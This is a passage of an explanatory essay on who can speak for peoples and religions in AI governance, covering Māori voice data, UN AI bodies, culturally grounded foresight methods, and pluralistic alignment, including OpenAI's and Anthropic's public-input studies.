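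Some Māori might welcome that tool. Someone in Sydney who wants to transcribe a grandmother's cassettes may care more about accuracy than about who trained the model. Te Hiku has no authority to speak for every Māori person. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI could have asked Māori organisations before it released Whisper, and some might have agreed on conditions.

Instead of releasing a model that produces a Māori voice, a researcher named Keegan began talks with Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the three *iwi*, or tribes, of Katipa, the speaker behind the voice. Keegan thinks guardianship should "sit with them", not with the university. This adds a collective decision to Katipa's individual one. One reason for doing so, according to Shedlock, whom the Spinoff interviewed, is that knowledge about a family or tribe belongs to many people at once. Shedlock calls the idea that one individual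 can own it "very Pākehā", or New Zealand European.

### Peoples with one recognised speaker, several or none

Keegan knew which three bodies to approach, and some traditions make the choice even easier. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued an encyclical on AI, which PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* describes as one of the most authoritative types of papal teaching. The pope wrote that it is "not permissible" to leave irreversible, lethal decisions to AI systems. An official who wants the Catholic Church's position on autonomous weapons can quote that sentence, and no Catholic bishop can dispute the pope's standing to write it.

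The encyclical is much weaker evidence of what Catholics think. Most American Catholics reject the ban on contraception that Paul VI restated in a 1968 encyclical, and many may disagree with Leo about weapons. The pope's situation is thus the reverse of the planner's, because he has authority even where he would be a poor guide to Catholics' opinions. An outside expert on Catholicism could have predicted in 2025 what the Church would teach about AI, but could not have made it Church teaching, as Leo's text did.

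No single leader speaks for all Buddhists. Many Tibetans revere the Dalai Lama, but monks in Sri Lanka don't take orders from him, and Thailand has its own Supreme Patriarch, whom the king appoints. China's government insists that it must approve the next Dalai Lama, while the present one said in July 2025 that only his foundation may recognise a successor. There could therefore be two Dalai Lamas, each with an official position on AI, and a UN office that invited only one of them would be taking a side.

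Smaller peoples can also have rival governing bodies. At Six Nations of the Grand River, a Haudenosaunee community in Ontario, the Canadian government replaced the traditional council of chiefs with an elected one in 1924. The chiefs never accepted this, and both councils still exist. If an AI company wanted to use recordings of Mohawk speakers there, one council might consent and the other refuse. Canada recognises the elected council, while the chiefs base their authority on the Great Law, which includes a duty to those not yet born. The UN Declaration favours institutions that a people chose for itself, which helps the chiefs' case, but some residents prefer to vote for their leaders.

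The Aymara have many local authorities in several countries and no single council that could speak for all of them. A planner can honestly report what particular Aymara organisations said and name them. This is less convenient than reporting a single "Aymara position", but it avoids treating an organisation as the representative of all Aymara when they didn't choose it.

### Seats, votes and hearings in 2026

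International bodies mostly avoid choosing who speaks for a people by giving the decisions to states. The main bodies that deal with AI, or with Indigenous peoples' interest in it, divide power as follows.

| Body | Who has a seat or decides | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, whom states appointed by a vote | Advise the panel informally |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, which negotiate any agreed text | Attend, speak and send submissions |
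| UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues | 16 experts, half nominated by governments and half chosen after consulting Indigenous organisations | Speak to the Forum, which can only make recommendations |
| India's AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | Governments, which could endorse a declaration that bound none of them | Attend and lobby |
| Proposed Manchester Compact | Members of the G20: 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Comment on Britain's proposed standards |

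The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. Under its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), panel members serve in a personal capacity, so a Nigerian member doesn't speak for Nigeria. The selection rules mention expertise, geography and gender, and allow at most two members of one nationality. They reserve no seats for Indigenous peoples or religions. The panel may only summarise evidence and can't tell governments what to do.

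States appointed the members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States voted against and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, wanted developing countries to have a fair part in shaping the rules.

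The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance above 4,200. A UN release carried by EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), emphasises that every government had an equal seat. An equal seat is a gain for countries that the G7 never invites.

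But a government's priorities can differ from those of its people. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only kind of contributor to put building technical capacity first, while most other kinds put safety first. The contributors chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of any country's citizens, but the gap is a reason not to treat a ministry's statement as a people's view.

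Even governments leave out some of their own views when they speak as a bloc. EJIL: Talk! notes that the statement by the Group of 77 and China didn't mention human rights, while Uruguay, which had spoken for the whole group five months earlier, called in its own statement for AI grounded in human rights law.

Indigenous peoples have no vote in the General Assembly. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025) recommended that UN bodies working on AI include Indigenous peoples, and offered to help find experts. A year later, five coalitions of civil society groups reported in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that the Dialogue had not sufficiently represented women and Indigenous peoples. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran diplomat who co-chaired the Dialogue, agreed that Indigenous voices were missing. According to meeting notes that the Global Network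 Initiative published, López partly blamed language barriers and urged participants to organise to bring these groups in next time.

It is hard to find anything that the panel or the Dialogue changed because an Indigenous people asked for it. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract of the co-chairs' summary, lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise and risks, unequal capacity between countries, human rights, and international cooperation. Indigenous peoples' consent isn't among them. More than 500 written submissions asked for the process to continue after July, but the General Assembly had already scheduled the 2027 meeting.

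The AI for Good Global Commission, another UN initiative launched that week, did less to include outsiders. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that its 40 or more members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but no one from civil society or universities.

The Permanent Forum gives Indigenous delegates a hearing, and in April 2026 they used it to warn that AI systems were taking traditional knowledge without consent, according to Grist's *Indigenous land defenders are being killed, AI is scraping their knowledge*. But states often ignore the Forum's recommendations. It has made over 1,000 in 25 years, and its own 2026 assessment found no corresponding system for carrying them out, as Grist's *The uncertain future of the UN's leading voice on Indigenous rights* (2026) explains. Many of the 200 people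 surveyed valued the Forum as a place to meet and be seen, but many also called it a "talk shop" or something similar. The trust fund that supports its work fell from over $300,000 in 2021 to under $50,000 in 2026.

Consent to AI also competes for attention with older concerns. In *IITC Highlights Important Recommendations in the Draft Final Report* (2026), the International Indian Treaty Council welcomes the Forum's calls for free, prior and informed consent on pesticides, mining and energy, but mentions no such calls on AI.

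The India summit gave civil society groups an occasion to organise. Members of the MAP-AI network prepared submissions to the UN Dialogue during and after the summit, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The submissions then went into a process in which governments decide what the agreed texts say.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026 and wants the G20 to sign it a year later. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: AI that does what people want and that they can stop, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. A Shia jurist and a Hawaiian farmer might support all four while disagreeing about what "good" means. Burnham says "elected governments serving the public"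 should decide, but the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose voters can't remove their national leaders. The African Union has a single seat for 55 countries. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, so the compact may make little progress.

The next chance to include Indigenous peoples is the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs have to seek agreement among governments on priorities for governing AI, and they must take other contributions into account. The Permanent Forum's next session will also be in New York that month. Indigenous delegates often struggle to get US visas or pay for the journey, so the Dialogue's organisers could start by inviting those already in the city for the Forum.

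## How foresight projects collect visions of the future from different cultures

At a UN meeting, an Indigenous delegate may get a few minutes to comment on a text that governments will negotiate. A foresight project can give the same person several days to describe the future they want before anyone has drafted anything. How much of their answer is preserved depends on who convenes the project, who does the imagining, who interprets the result and who owns it. If a company in San Francisco invites Yoruba diviners to imagine a good future with AI but has its own staff write the summary, the staff decide what everyone else learns about the diviners' ideas.

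### Scholars who write about a region

Some projects ask scholars to explain how people in a region already imagine AI. The Global AI Narratives project did this from 2018 to 2022. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, it studied how different cultures see the risks and benefits of AI and what influences their views. Stephen Cave, the centre's director, and Kanta Dihal edited the resulting book, *Imagining AI*. Each of its 25 chapters covers a region or culture, with material ranging from ancient philosophy to science fiction and government policy. One chapter is about AI in the stories of the Bengali film-maker Satyajit Ray. Jason Edward Lewis, who edited the Indigenous position paper on AI, wrote another.

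In this design, the people imagining the future usually know nothing about the project. Ray wrote for young Bengali readers and had no reason to please AI planners, whereas workshop participants may say what their hosts hope to hear. But a novelist's vision may be unusual in the novelist's own country, and a single chapter has little room to show how much people there disagree. A planner who cited Ray's stories as the Indian view of AI would repeat the mistake people made with Sinofuturism.

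DeepMind's ethics unit funded the project with two charities, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Leverhulme Trust. No funder could change what Ray had written. But an AI company can learn a lot by paying scholars to study how the world sees AI without giving anyone a say in what it builds. The project aimed to understand perceptions, so it could achieve its aim even if no company or government changed its plans. It would fail as a way of including other cultures if planners cited the book as proof that they had consulted the world without changing their scenarios.

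### Religious thinkers as invited authors

Other projects ask insiders to present their own views. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, runs a series of guest essays and meetings called *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*. The institute points out that about 84% of people follow a traditional religion, yet strategic discussions of AI mostly ignore religious views. Between May 2024 and January 2025, it published essays from Hindu, Catholic, Jewish, Islamic and Buddhist perspectives.

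The essays set out different goals. In the Hindu essay's positive future, people use AI to increase human welfare, promote sustainability and "advance spiritual evolution". In *The Future and the Artificial*, the Islamic essay, Chaudhary (2024) wants people and communities to be free to refuse AI in everything from devices to public institutions, without being disadvantaged.

Chaudhary objects to the institute's question about what a positive future with AI would look like, because it assumes that AI is coming whether people want it or not and leaves them only to "negotiate the terms of the surrender". Chaudhary then draws on two stories about Moses in the Qur'an. In one, Pharaoh's sorcerers make ropes and staffs look like living snakes, which helps to keep an oppressive ruler in power. Chaudhary compares them to AI engineers, whose systems seem to have minds while the computers and human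 workers behind them stay out of sight. In the other, a man called al-Samiri persuades the people to melt down their gold to make a lowing calf, which they worship. Chaudhary thinks AI companies are melting down humanity's art and writing in the same way, and that some people have begun to revere the result. For Chaudhary, a good future must leave people able to turn away from such an idol.

Suppose a hospital in Lucknow uses AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first. By the Hindu essay's standard, the hospital could defend the system by showing that patients recover faster. Chaudhary would also want patients who decline the AI system to see a doctor just as soon. That would be expensive, because the hospital would need staff who could do the same job without AI. And if a whole town votes to keep AI out of its hospital, residents who wanted the faster recovery lose it.

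This contrast is useful to a planner who might otherwise write a single scenario called "the religious view". But each essay has only one author, and no mosque or temple chose that author. Chaudhary was a visiting scholar at the same Cambridge centre that produced *Imagining AI*, so projects that look for outside voices may keep finding people AI researchers already know.

The institute's own aims also affect the answers. It favours narrow AI tools for particular problems and opposes the race to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. In 2024 its president, Max Tegmark, urged the Catholic Church to distinguish helpful tools from the pursuit of a "digital god". A year later he took part in a Vatican workshop that appealed to Pope Leo XIV for a ban on developing superintelligence. Religious thinkers who share these worries are more likely to accept the institute's invitation,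 and perhaps to receive one. The institute did publish Chaudhary's attack on its question, but a right to refuse AI suits a campaign to slow AI down. An essay by a believer who thinks God wants humanity to build superintelligence would be better evidence that the invitation was open to all views, but none of the institute's short summaries of the five essays describes one.

Funders sometimes pay for criticism of their own work. A Canadian development research agency and Britain's foreign and development ministry funded an article from the Global Center on AI Governance. The article argues that Western development policy has continued colonial patterns in Africa, and that AI companies now present artificial general intelligence as everyone's future. It adds that people in Zambia count responsibility towards others as part of intelligence, so a machine that passed every Western test might still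 seem unintelligent there.

The Future of Life Institute has also helped to organise meetings with local religious bodies:

- In Abuja, in November 2024, Nigerian Christian and Muslim leaders agreed that religious leaders should take the lead in steering AI in Nigeria, through education and governance among other things. Two national newspapers covered their communiqué.
- In Nairobi, in July 2025, the All Africa Conference of Churches brought together 25 bishops and archbishops. Will Jones, who leads the institute's work on religion, ran sessions on the threats that the race to artificial general intelligence poses to African culture and society.
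- In Haridwar, in September 2025, a Hindu organisation, the All World Gayatri Parivar, hosted an official preparatory event for India's AI summit. The speaker of India's lower house attended, as did Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both Skype and the institute.

The local hosts are an advantage because a bishops' conference or a Muslim council can act on its decisions after the visitors leave. But when a campaigner explains the danger to 25 bishops and then asks what worries them, some of the answers will repeat what the campaigner said. Narayan's story of Indian nationalists who adopted a British description of India shows how hard it is to tell a repeated view from a conviction. The organisers could ask each bishop to write down hopes and fears for AI before the first session and again after the last. If the first answers varied and the later ones resembled the views on the institute's website,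 the bishops would have learned something, but the meeting would be poor evidence of what African churches want.

### A foresight workshop based on a Rajasthani shrine

Inviting more people may not help much if the method favours certain kinds of answers. As a student in Toronto, the Indian designer Pupul Bisht had to write about a favourite story set in the future. Bisht spent two weeks looking for an Indian one and asked roughly a dozen relatives, but ended up writing about H. G. Wells. A classmate wondered whether Indian culture lacked any thinking about the future. In *Decolonizing Futures*, Bisht (2017) set out to find whether Indians have a different way of telling stories about the future and whether foresight projects could use it.

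Bisht first ran a workshop in which 20 people drew metaphors for the future and each table chose one to work with. A South Asian participant drew Poppins, a packet of mixed sweets sold in India in the 1990s, because she liked not knowing which flavour came next. Her table didn't know the sweets, so she had to search for a North American equivalent. At another table, a man drew the box of chocolates from *Forrest Gump*, which has nearly the same meaning, and everyone understood him immediately. A group in a hurry tends to choose an image that needs no explanation, which put the Poppins at a disadvantage even though nobody had excluded them.

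Bisht's alternative came from the Kaavad, a painted wooden shrine from Rajasthan in north-western India, built as a box with many hinged panels. For about 400 years, travelling storytellers have carried these shrines to the families who support them, including people who couldn't reach a temple or weren't allowed into one. The storyteller opens the panels in turn and points at the figures with a peacock feather. The figures are deliberately generic, so the same painted man can be a god in one telling and the listener's grandfather in another.

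A Kaavad performance follows the stages of a pilgrimage, and Bisht based a workshop on those stages. Each group gets a cardboard Kaavad with six blank panels around a central one.

| Stage of the pilgrimage | What the group does |
|---|---|
| The pilgrim decides to go | Agrees to take part |
| Leaves home | Draws a metaphor for the future it wants |
| Feels a lack and gives up a familiar identity | Fills three panels: the official history of the problem, personal and cultural memories of it, and the present |
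| Endures a hard journey | Fills a panel with barriers to change |
| Meets other travellers | Fills a panel with allies |
| Arrives and bathes | Fills a panel with values to keep, drop or adopt |
| Performs rituals with a priest | Puts its metaphor on the central panel and rehearses a story |
| Sees the deity | Tells the story to the other groups |
| Pays the priest, who records the visit | Discusses which steps would bring that future closer |
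| Returns home | Joins a circle to reconsider what its members do now |

Nine members of a youth network in Ontario, some Indigenous and some not, tried this for six hours, with two joining by video from Thunder Bay. Working in two groups, they asked how to heal from colonial trauma over the next 30 years. Both groups chose circular images for the future. One revealed its central panel first, then moved back and forth in time to explain how people had got there. The other had its listeners walk in a spiral while it told a story whose main character was water, which it called "she". Bisht had asked for human allies, but both groups also listed non-human ones such as trees, earth and water. Technology wasn't central to either story.

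Bisht concludes that the method let participants express their own worldviews. The results are consistent with that, but other explanations are possible. People who want to heal from colonial trauma might well leave technology out whatever method they use, and members of an activist network may already think of rivers as allies. It would help to give every group the same question and have half use the Kaavad and half use a standard foresight method, such as a grid of four scenarios built from two uncertainties.

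The pilot also can't show whether the method suits the tradition it came from. None of the nine participants was Indian, and Bisht acknowledges that testing the method with people who hold an Indian worldview was essential but beyond the project's means. The pilot used the Kaavad, a Rajasthani form, to tell Canadian stories, and Bisht didn't claim that these stories showed what Rajasthanis want.

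The groups kept control over the meaning of their stories because the generic pictures are hard to interpret without the storyteller there to explain them. This also makes the results hard to use. A planner who had only the two cardboard shrines would see stickers of trees and traffic signs and have to guess what they meant. If the planner then reported "a vision of harmony with nature", the storytellers would lose the control over meaning that the method was supposed to give them.

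### The Entangled Time Tree

Many foresight practitioners draw the future as a cone that widens from a single present. Terry, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Inviting a decolonial praxis for future imaginaries of nature*, replace it with a baobab, which they call the Entangled Time Tree. The roots are different pasts, including lost and disputed ones. The trunk is several presents, since people live through the same year in very different conditions. They give three examples of branches:

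- One curves back towards the past in a loop instead of moving away from it.
- One follows Sankofa, an Akan idea whose symbol is a bird that flies forward with its head turned back. People go back for what was good in the past and take it with them.
- One contains several cones, because people disagree about where the limits of the possible lie.

The roots are probably the most practical part of the tree. The hippopotamus hunters around Lake Tana in Ethiopia once spoke a language called Weyto, and their stories in it were lost when the language died out. Suppose a town there is planning software to warn farmers of drought. If planners train it only on written records, it will treat the years that only Weyto speakers remembered as years without drought. Using the tree, residents would first separate what they know about past droughts from what they dispute and what nobody recorded.

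But someone has to decide which accounts of the past everybody accepts. Terry and colleagues give the example that European powers ruled all of Africa except Ethiopia at some point. Most historians would also exempt Liberia, and Italy occupied Ethiopia from 1936 to 1941.

The tree also combines Akan, Yoruba, Somali, Zambian and Senegalese material into a single picture of African time. Terry and colleagues are more careful than Mbiti was, because they warn against treating African identity as one fixed thing, but a planner who saw only the diagram might miss that warning. Five of the six researchers worked at a research centre in Stockholm, so much of the interpreting happened in Sweden, though they may have grown up elsewhere. They admit that the figure still suggests a line from past to future, and they offer it as a "talking point", not a tested method. A foresight report could easily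 misuse it as decoration by printing a baobab on the cover without changing the usual projections.

Next Generation Foresight Practitioners' *Alternative and Indigenous Futures Hub* maps tools and the people who use them, and its contacts include practitioners from Uganda and Morocco. Collecting methods this way makes them easier to find, but also easier to use where nobody is present who could object to how they are used. The hub asks members to respect the people whose knowledge they draw on.

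### Research that communities direct

In participatory action research, members of a community help choose the question, gather the evidence and act on the answer. They might photograph their own streets or put on a play about a problem instead of answering a visitor's survey. *The future as a public good* recommends this approach for foresight in Africa and makes an economic argument for it. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Imagining the future fits that definition, but experts can turn it into a club good by demanding degrees and technical jargon, or into a private good by charging for it. In 1994, for example, Western experts led work on an official vision of West Africa in 2020.

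The argument leaves out the fact that public money is limited. A farmer in Togo can imagine 2060 without any funding, but the agriculture ministry has one budget, and money it spends on the future one farmer wants can't be spent on the future another wants. So teaching people to imagine the future won't be enough if they have no influence over the budget.

The paper addresses this problem more directly with eight questions from the Māori scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith. People should ask what research they want done, whom it is for, who will benefit, who will own it, what difference it will make, how they will know it was worthwhile, how they want it done and who will carry it out. If a funder fixes the topic, schedule and final report before the community hears of the project, it has already answered most of these questions. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether asking them leads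 to different plans.

*Framings in Indigenous futures thinking* (Cheok, van Velden and colleagues, 2025), a review of Indigenous futures work, screened more than 11,000 publications and kept 64 that involved Indigenous people in actual exercises about the future. Non-Indigenous researchers led most of them, though Indigenous leadership has become more common since 2019. The review also rated how strongly Indigenous people were involved in each part of the work.

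| Part of the work | Publications with strong Indigenous involvement |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | 45% |
| Making products such as videos or reports | 42% |
| Ethics | 28% |
| Designing the process | 27% |
| Membership of the research team | 16% |
| Authorship | 14% |
| Decisions about intellectual property | 13% |

Indigenous people were therefore most involved in supplying material and least involved in deciding who would own it. Only about half the publications reported on ethics or intellectual property, so some of the low figures may reflect poor reporting. The review covered only work in English, mostly from Canada, the United States and Australia. It would also miss any community that made its own plan but never wrote a paper about it.

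Small changes in procedure could shift some control to communities. At one project's annual meeting, community representatives met without the researchers and returned with 15 flip-chart sheets of criticism and recommendations. Sámi artists had more control at their 2018 Márkomeannu festival, where they presented their own vision of the future without needing an outside researcher to interpret it for the audience. They set the festival a hundred years ahead, in a story where Indigenous enclaves have preserved nature and culture while the rest of the world suffers from environmental and social collapse.

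The median project looked 20 years ahead, though Cheok and colleagues praise Indigenous traditions for thinking over far longer periods. Horizons were short in Indigenous-led projects too, so outside researchers and their funders may not be to blame. Communities may simply have urgent problems, such as a fishery that could fail within ten years.

### Three ways to value nature at IPBES

Among official scenarios, those for biodiversity have gone furthest in including diverse values. IPBES, an intergovernmental body, assesses biodiversity science for governments, as the IPCC does for climate change. Governments have agreed on a vision of "living in harmony with nature" by 2050, but unlike a limit on warming, this vision means different things to different people. Earlier scenarios mostly treated nature as something that development uses or damages.

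IPBES's *The Nature Futures Framework* replaces this with a triangle. Each corner is a reason to value nature, and a scenario can go anywhere inside. A mangrove forest on a tropical coast shows the difference:

- *Nature for nature*: the forest has value in itself, so people should let it grow and change without them.
- *Nature for society*: the forest is valuable because it blocks storm waves and shelters young fish that people later catch.
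- *Nature as culture*, or *one with nature*: the forest matters because of the relationship people have with it, including how they fish there, what they teach their children and where they bury their dead.

These three were chosen by researchers, not by the peoples whose values they describe. Woodhouse (2026), in *Conceptualizing Irreconcilable Disagreements in the Nature Futures Framework*, recounts that an IPBES expert group worked on the framework between 2016 and 2019. The experts compared many visions of how people relate to nature and arrived at the triangle while trying to fit them all in. Pereira, Davies and colleagues (2020) then published it in *Developing multiscale and integrative nature–people scenarios using the Nature Futures Framework*. According to an illustration in *Methodological Guidance for using the Nature Futures Framework*, IPBES held a workshop on the framework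 in 2021 with a focus on Indigenous and local knowledge. The triangle already existed by then, so participants could comment on its corners but had missed the stage when someone might have proposed a different shape.

In 2022 the governments that belong to IPBES "welcomed the foundations" of the framework and invited scientists to test it. This is progress compared with an essay series, because future IPBES assessments can draw on scenarios that start from all three kinds of value. However, the decision does not commit any government to protecting ecosystems such as mangroves.

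IPBES also admits that the framework may not capture every worldview. Its diagram shows some others next to the triangle, with a note that they don't match it one to one. Computer modellers need positions inside the triangle, so a worldview beside it can easily appear in the diagram without affecting the models' results. Cheok and colleagues found a similar pattern in Indigenous futures work, where projects that used more modelling included fewer Indigenous ideas.

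Woodhouse criticizes the triangle's designers for treating the space between two corners as a gradient, on which someone can hold a bit of each value. Policies can lie on a gradient, but Woodhouse argues that valuing nature for itself can't blend with valuing it only for its uses, because people who think a forest has value in itself deny that its usefulness could settle what people may do to it.

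Suppose two people both want to protect 60% of a forest. One thinks the forest has a right to exist and accepts some logging as a compromise. The other calculated that protecting 60% brings in the most money from tourism and timber. They are at the same point on the triangle, so a planner might conclude that they have the same values. But if the price of timber doubles, only the second will want to cut more trees. A scenario that runs to 2050 will probably include such a change, so this mistake matters more in foresight than in a vote on next year's budget. Woodhouse suggests either leaving the middle of the triangle empty or saying that it shows policies. The second option seems more useful to planners, as long as they also ask people why they chose a policy.

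### When visions are collected and no plan changes

All these designs can produce visions that nobody uses. Cheok and colleagues found that it was often unclear whether policymakers had taken up the futures that communities described, and many projects hadn't evaluated their own process. The Future of Life Institute lists the politicians who came to Haridwar but no decision that changed afterwards. This does harm if it happens often, because people who spend days imagining a future for visitors and then hear nothing have good reason to refuse the next invitation.

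Participants also agree more easily when a project stops at visions. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on how freely developers should share AI models. The workshop went further than most by turning visions into actions and a research agenda. Participants shared high-level hopes for openness, and the organisers could have reported a consensus if they had stopped there. But when participants had to say what anyone should do, they disagreed over whether to make openness mandatory and whether it was a goal in itself or only a means. Of the 23 authors, 18 worked in the United States, so the cultural distance between them was much smaller than that between Chaudhary and a company that sells AI assistants.

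An organiser can reduce the risk by choosing which decision the meetings will inform before inviting anyone. This is easier for Japanese towns that use Future Design, because the town that holds the workshop also makes the plan. Other organisers could publish the draft plan, the name of the official who will decide on it and the date of the decision. After the meetings, the official would publish the final version with a reason for each request it leaves out. These reasons would help readers tell whether an unchanged plan means that participants liked the draft or that nobody listened to them.

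Such a record is easiest to check when a vision implies something specific. Any patient at the hospital in Lucknow could ask at the desk whether the rules let them decline the AI and keep their place in the queue, whereas scholars could argue for years about whether the hospital had respected an Islamic conception of the future.

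## How AI systems and long-term plans combine values that conflict

The hospital in Lucknow could follow only one rule for its queue, however many visions of a good future it collected. AI companies have the same problem with far more people, because a single language model answers questions in nearly every country. Developers train it partly on people's ratings of its answers, and usually aim for what raters prefer on average. If most raters like blunt advice and a minority find it rude, the model learns to be blunt, and the training treats the minority's ratings as noise. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people with different values instead of fitting the systems to one averaged set.

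### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways an AI model could be pluralistic. Suppose a woman in Amman asks a model whether a robot should look after her elderly father.

- An Overton-pluralistic model would give every reasonable answer. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.) It might explain why children should care for their parents in person, why her father's safety should come first and why he should decide for himself.
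- A steerably pluralistic model would answer faithfully from a perspective that she chose, such as that of a Sunni jurist.
- A distributionally pluralistic model would give each answer as often as some population does. If 70% of Jordanians would refuse the robot, the model would advise against it in about 70 of every 100 conversations.

Matching a population helps researchers simulate surveys, but it would give the woman advice chosen at random. Someone also has to choose the population, which could be Jordanians, Muslims or everyone who uses the model.

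Giving every reasonable answer suits her better, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues would include answers that have some evidence, even if it is inconclusive, or that large parts of the population accept. To measure acceptance, they suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. A minimum of 1% of the world's population would be about 80 million people, so a view held only by Māori or Balinese people could not qualify by popularity. A developer could instead set the minimum within each people, but would then need a list of peoples.

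Models already present multiple points of view to some extent. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) relays the argument that ordinary training is compatible with Overton pluralism, since long answers usually mention a few points of view. An earlier system used one model to merge the answers of other models, each representing a particular community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give a range of views directly.

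Steering comes closest to what a Confucian or Muslim family might want from an assistant, but it depends on how well the model knows the perspective. Tests of personas have found that accuracy varies a lot between populations. A model can also reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow an organisation's way of making decisions. In one domain, models that differed greatly in how well they did this were about equally accurate in their final answers. A model that advised against the robot only because robots are expensive would agree with a family that values personal care, but its advice would change if the price fell.

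The training that makes models helpful may also narrow their range of opinions. Sorensen and colleagues compared raw models with versions that developers had trained further on instructions or human preferences. They measured the distance between each model's spread of answers to opinion surveys and a country's, where 0 means identical. For Japan, further training increased the distance from 0.33 to 0.51 for Google's Gemma and from 0.40 to 0.55 for the larger of two Llama 2 models. The distance between Americans and Japanese people was 0.26, so even the raw models were further from Japanese opinion than Americans were. These models are now very old, but tests from 2026 still find that simulated answers vary less than real ones.

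### Two companies ask the public

None of the three forms determines how a model should behave when nobody has specified a perspective. Companies set that default behavior, and two have recently asked many people for their views.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 1,000 | 80,508 users of its model Claude |
| Countries | 19 | 159 |
| Languages | Everyone had to read English, but could write in their own language | 70 |
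| Task | Rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts | Talk to an AI interviewer about hopes and fears |
| Effect | Some changes to the company's written rules | General guidance for building Claude |

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared how people ranked a set of answers with how a reasoning model ranked them using the Model Spec, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Participants didn't read the document, but they agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

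The 80% agreement is hard to judge. If OpenAI compared answers two at a time, guessing at random would produce 50%. The reasoning model had also learned from data about human preferences before it applied the Model Spec, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than the rules.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and set aside the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The company was less willing to change its highest-level rules, and it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and the other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each. OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

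Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* has a much larger sample and is plausibly the largest study of its kind, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, and Claude then categorized the answers. 67% of interviewees felt positive about AI, and no country fell below 60%. People in Africa and South Asia were especially interested in starting businesses without the usual funding, while North Americans more often wanted help managing busy lives. East Asians mentioned governance and surveillance less than people in any other region, and worried more about losing the ability to think for themselves.

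Everyone in the sample had a Claude account, so the high approval is unsurprising. People who refuse to use AI on religious grounds could not take part. About 23,000 participants came from North America and only about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa, though sub-Saharan Africa has more than three times North America's population. Anthropic writes that the interviews inform how it builds Claude and reinforced the importance of work already under way, which is a much vaguer effect than a change to a written rule.

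OpenAI's participants had more influence on the rules, while Anthropic's had more freedom to say what mattered to them. But Anthropic's opening question was what AI would do "for you" if you could wave a magic wand. Chaudhary, who objected to being asked for a positive future with AI, might have objected to this question too. It invites people to picture themselves as customers, and a person who wanted AI to leave the village alone would have to reframe the question to say so.

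### Ontological flattening

Interviewing more people wouldn't remove the need to sort their answers. Anthropic assigned each person's main hope to one category, such as "financial independence". That category included an entrepreneur in Honduras who imagined relaxing while AI built up wealth. It was also unusually common in East Asia, where people often connected it with family duties. One Korean user, for example, wanted money for their parents' retirement. Researchers noticed the difference when they read the interviews, but a planner who saw only the percentages would think these people wanted the same thing.

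Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, gives the name "ontological flattening" to a more serious version of this problem. An AI system's ontology is its working assumptions about what exists, what can be measured and what counts as evidence. Flattening has occurred when all of the following are true:

1. The original idea is disputed or depends on its setting or history.
2. The system turns it into a fixed category, measure or rule.
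3. Disagreement, uncertainty or refusal to answer disappears from view, or developers treat it as noise.
4. The people affected have no real power to contest or change the result.

All AI systems simplify, so the last two conditions are needed to distinguish flattening from ordinary simplification. A model could offer five perspectives on whether a street is safe and still flatten the idea of safety if all five are based on the assumption that a camera can measure it.

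One of Mushkani's cases is a project on images of public spaces in Montreal. Over two years, people from 30 community organisations suggested 634 ideas about what makes such spaces good. Workshops reduced these to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Participants then compared pairs of AI-generated images on these criteria 37,710 times, and the researchers used the results to train an image model.

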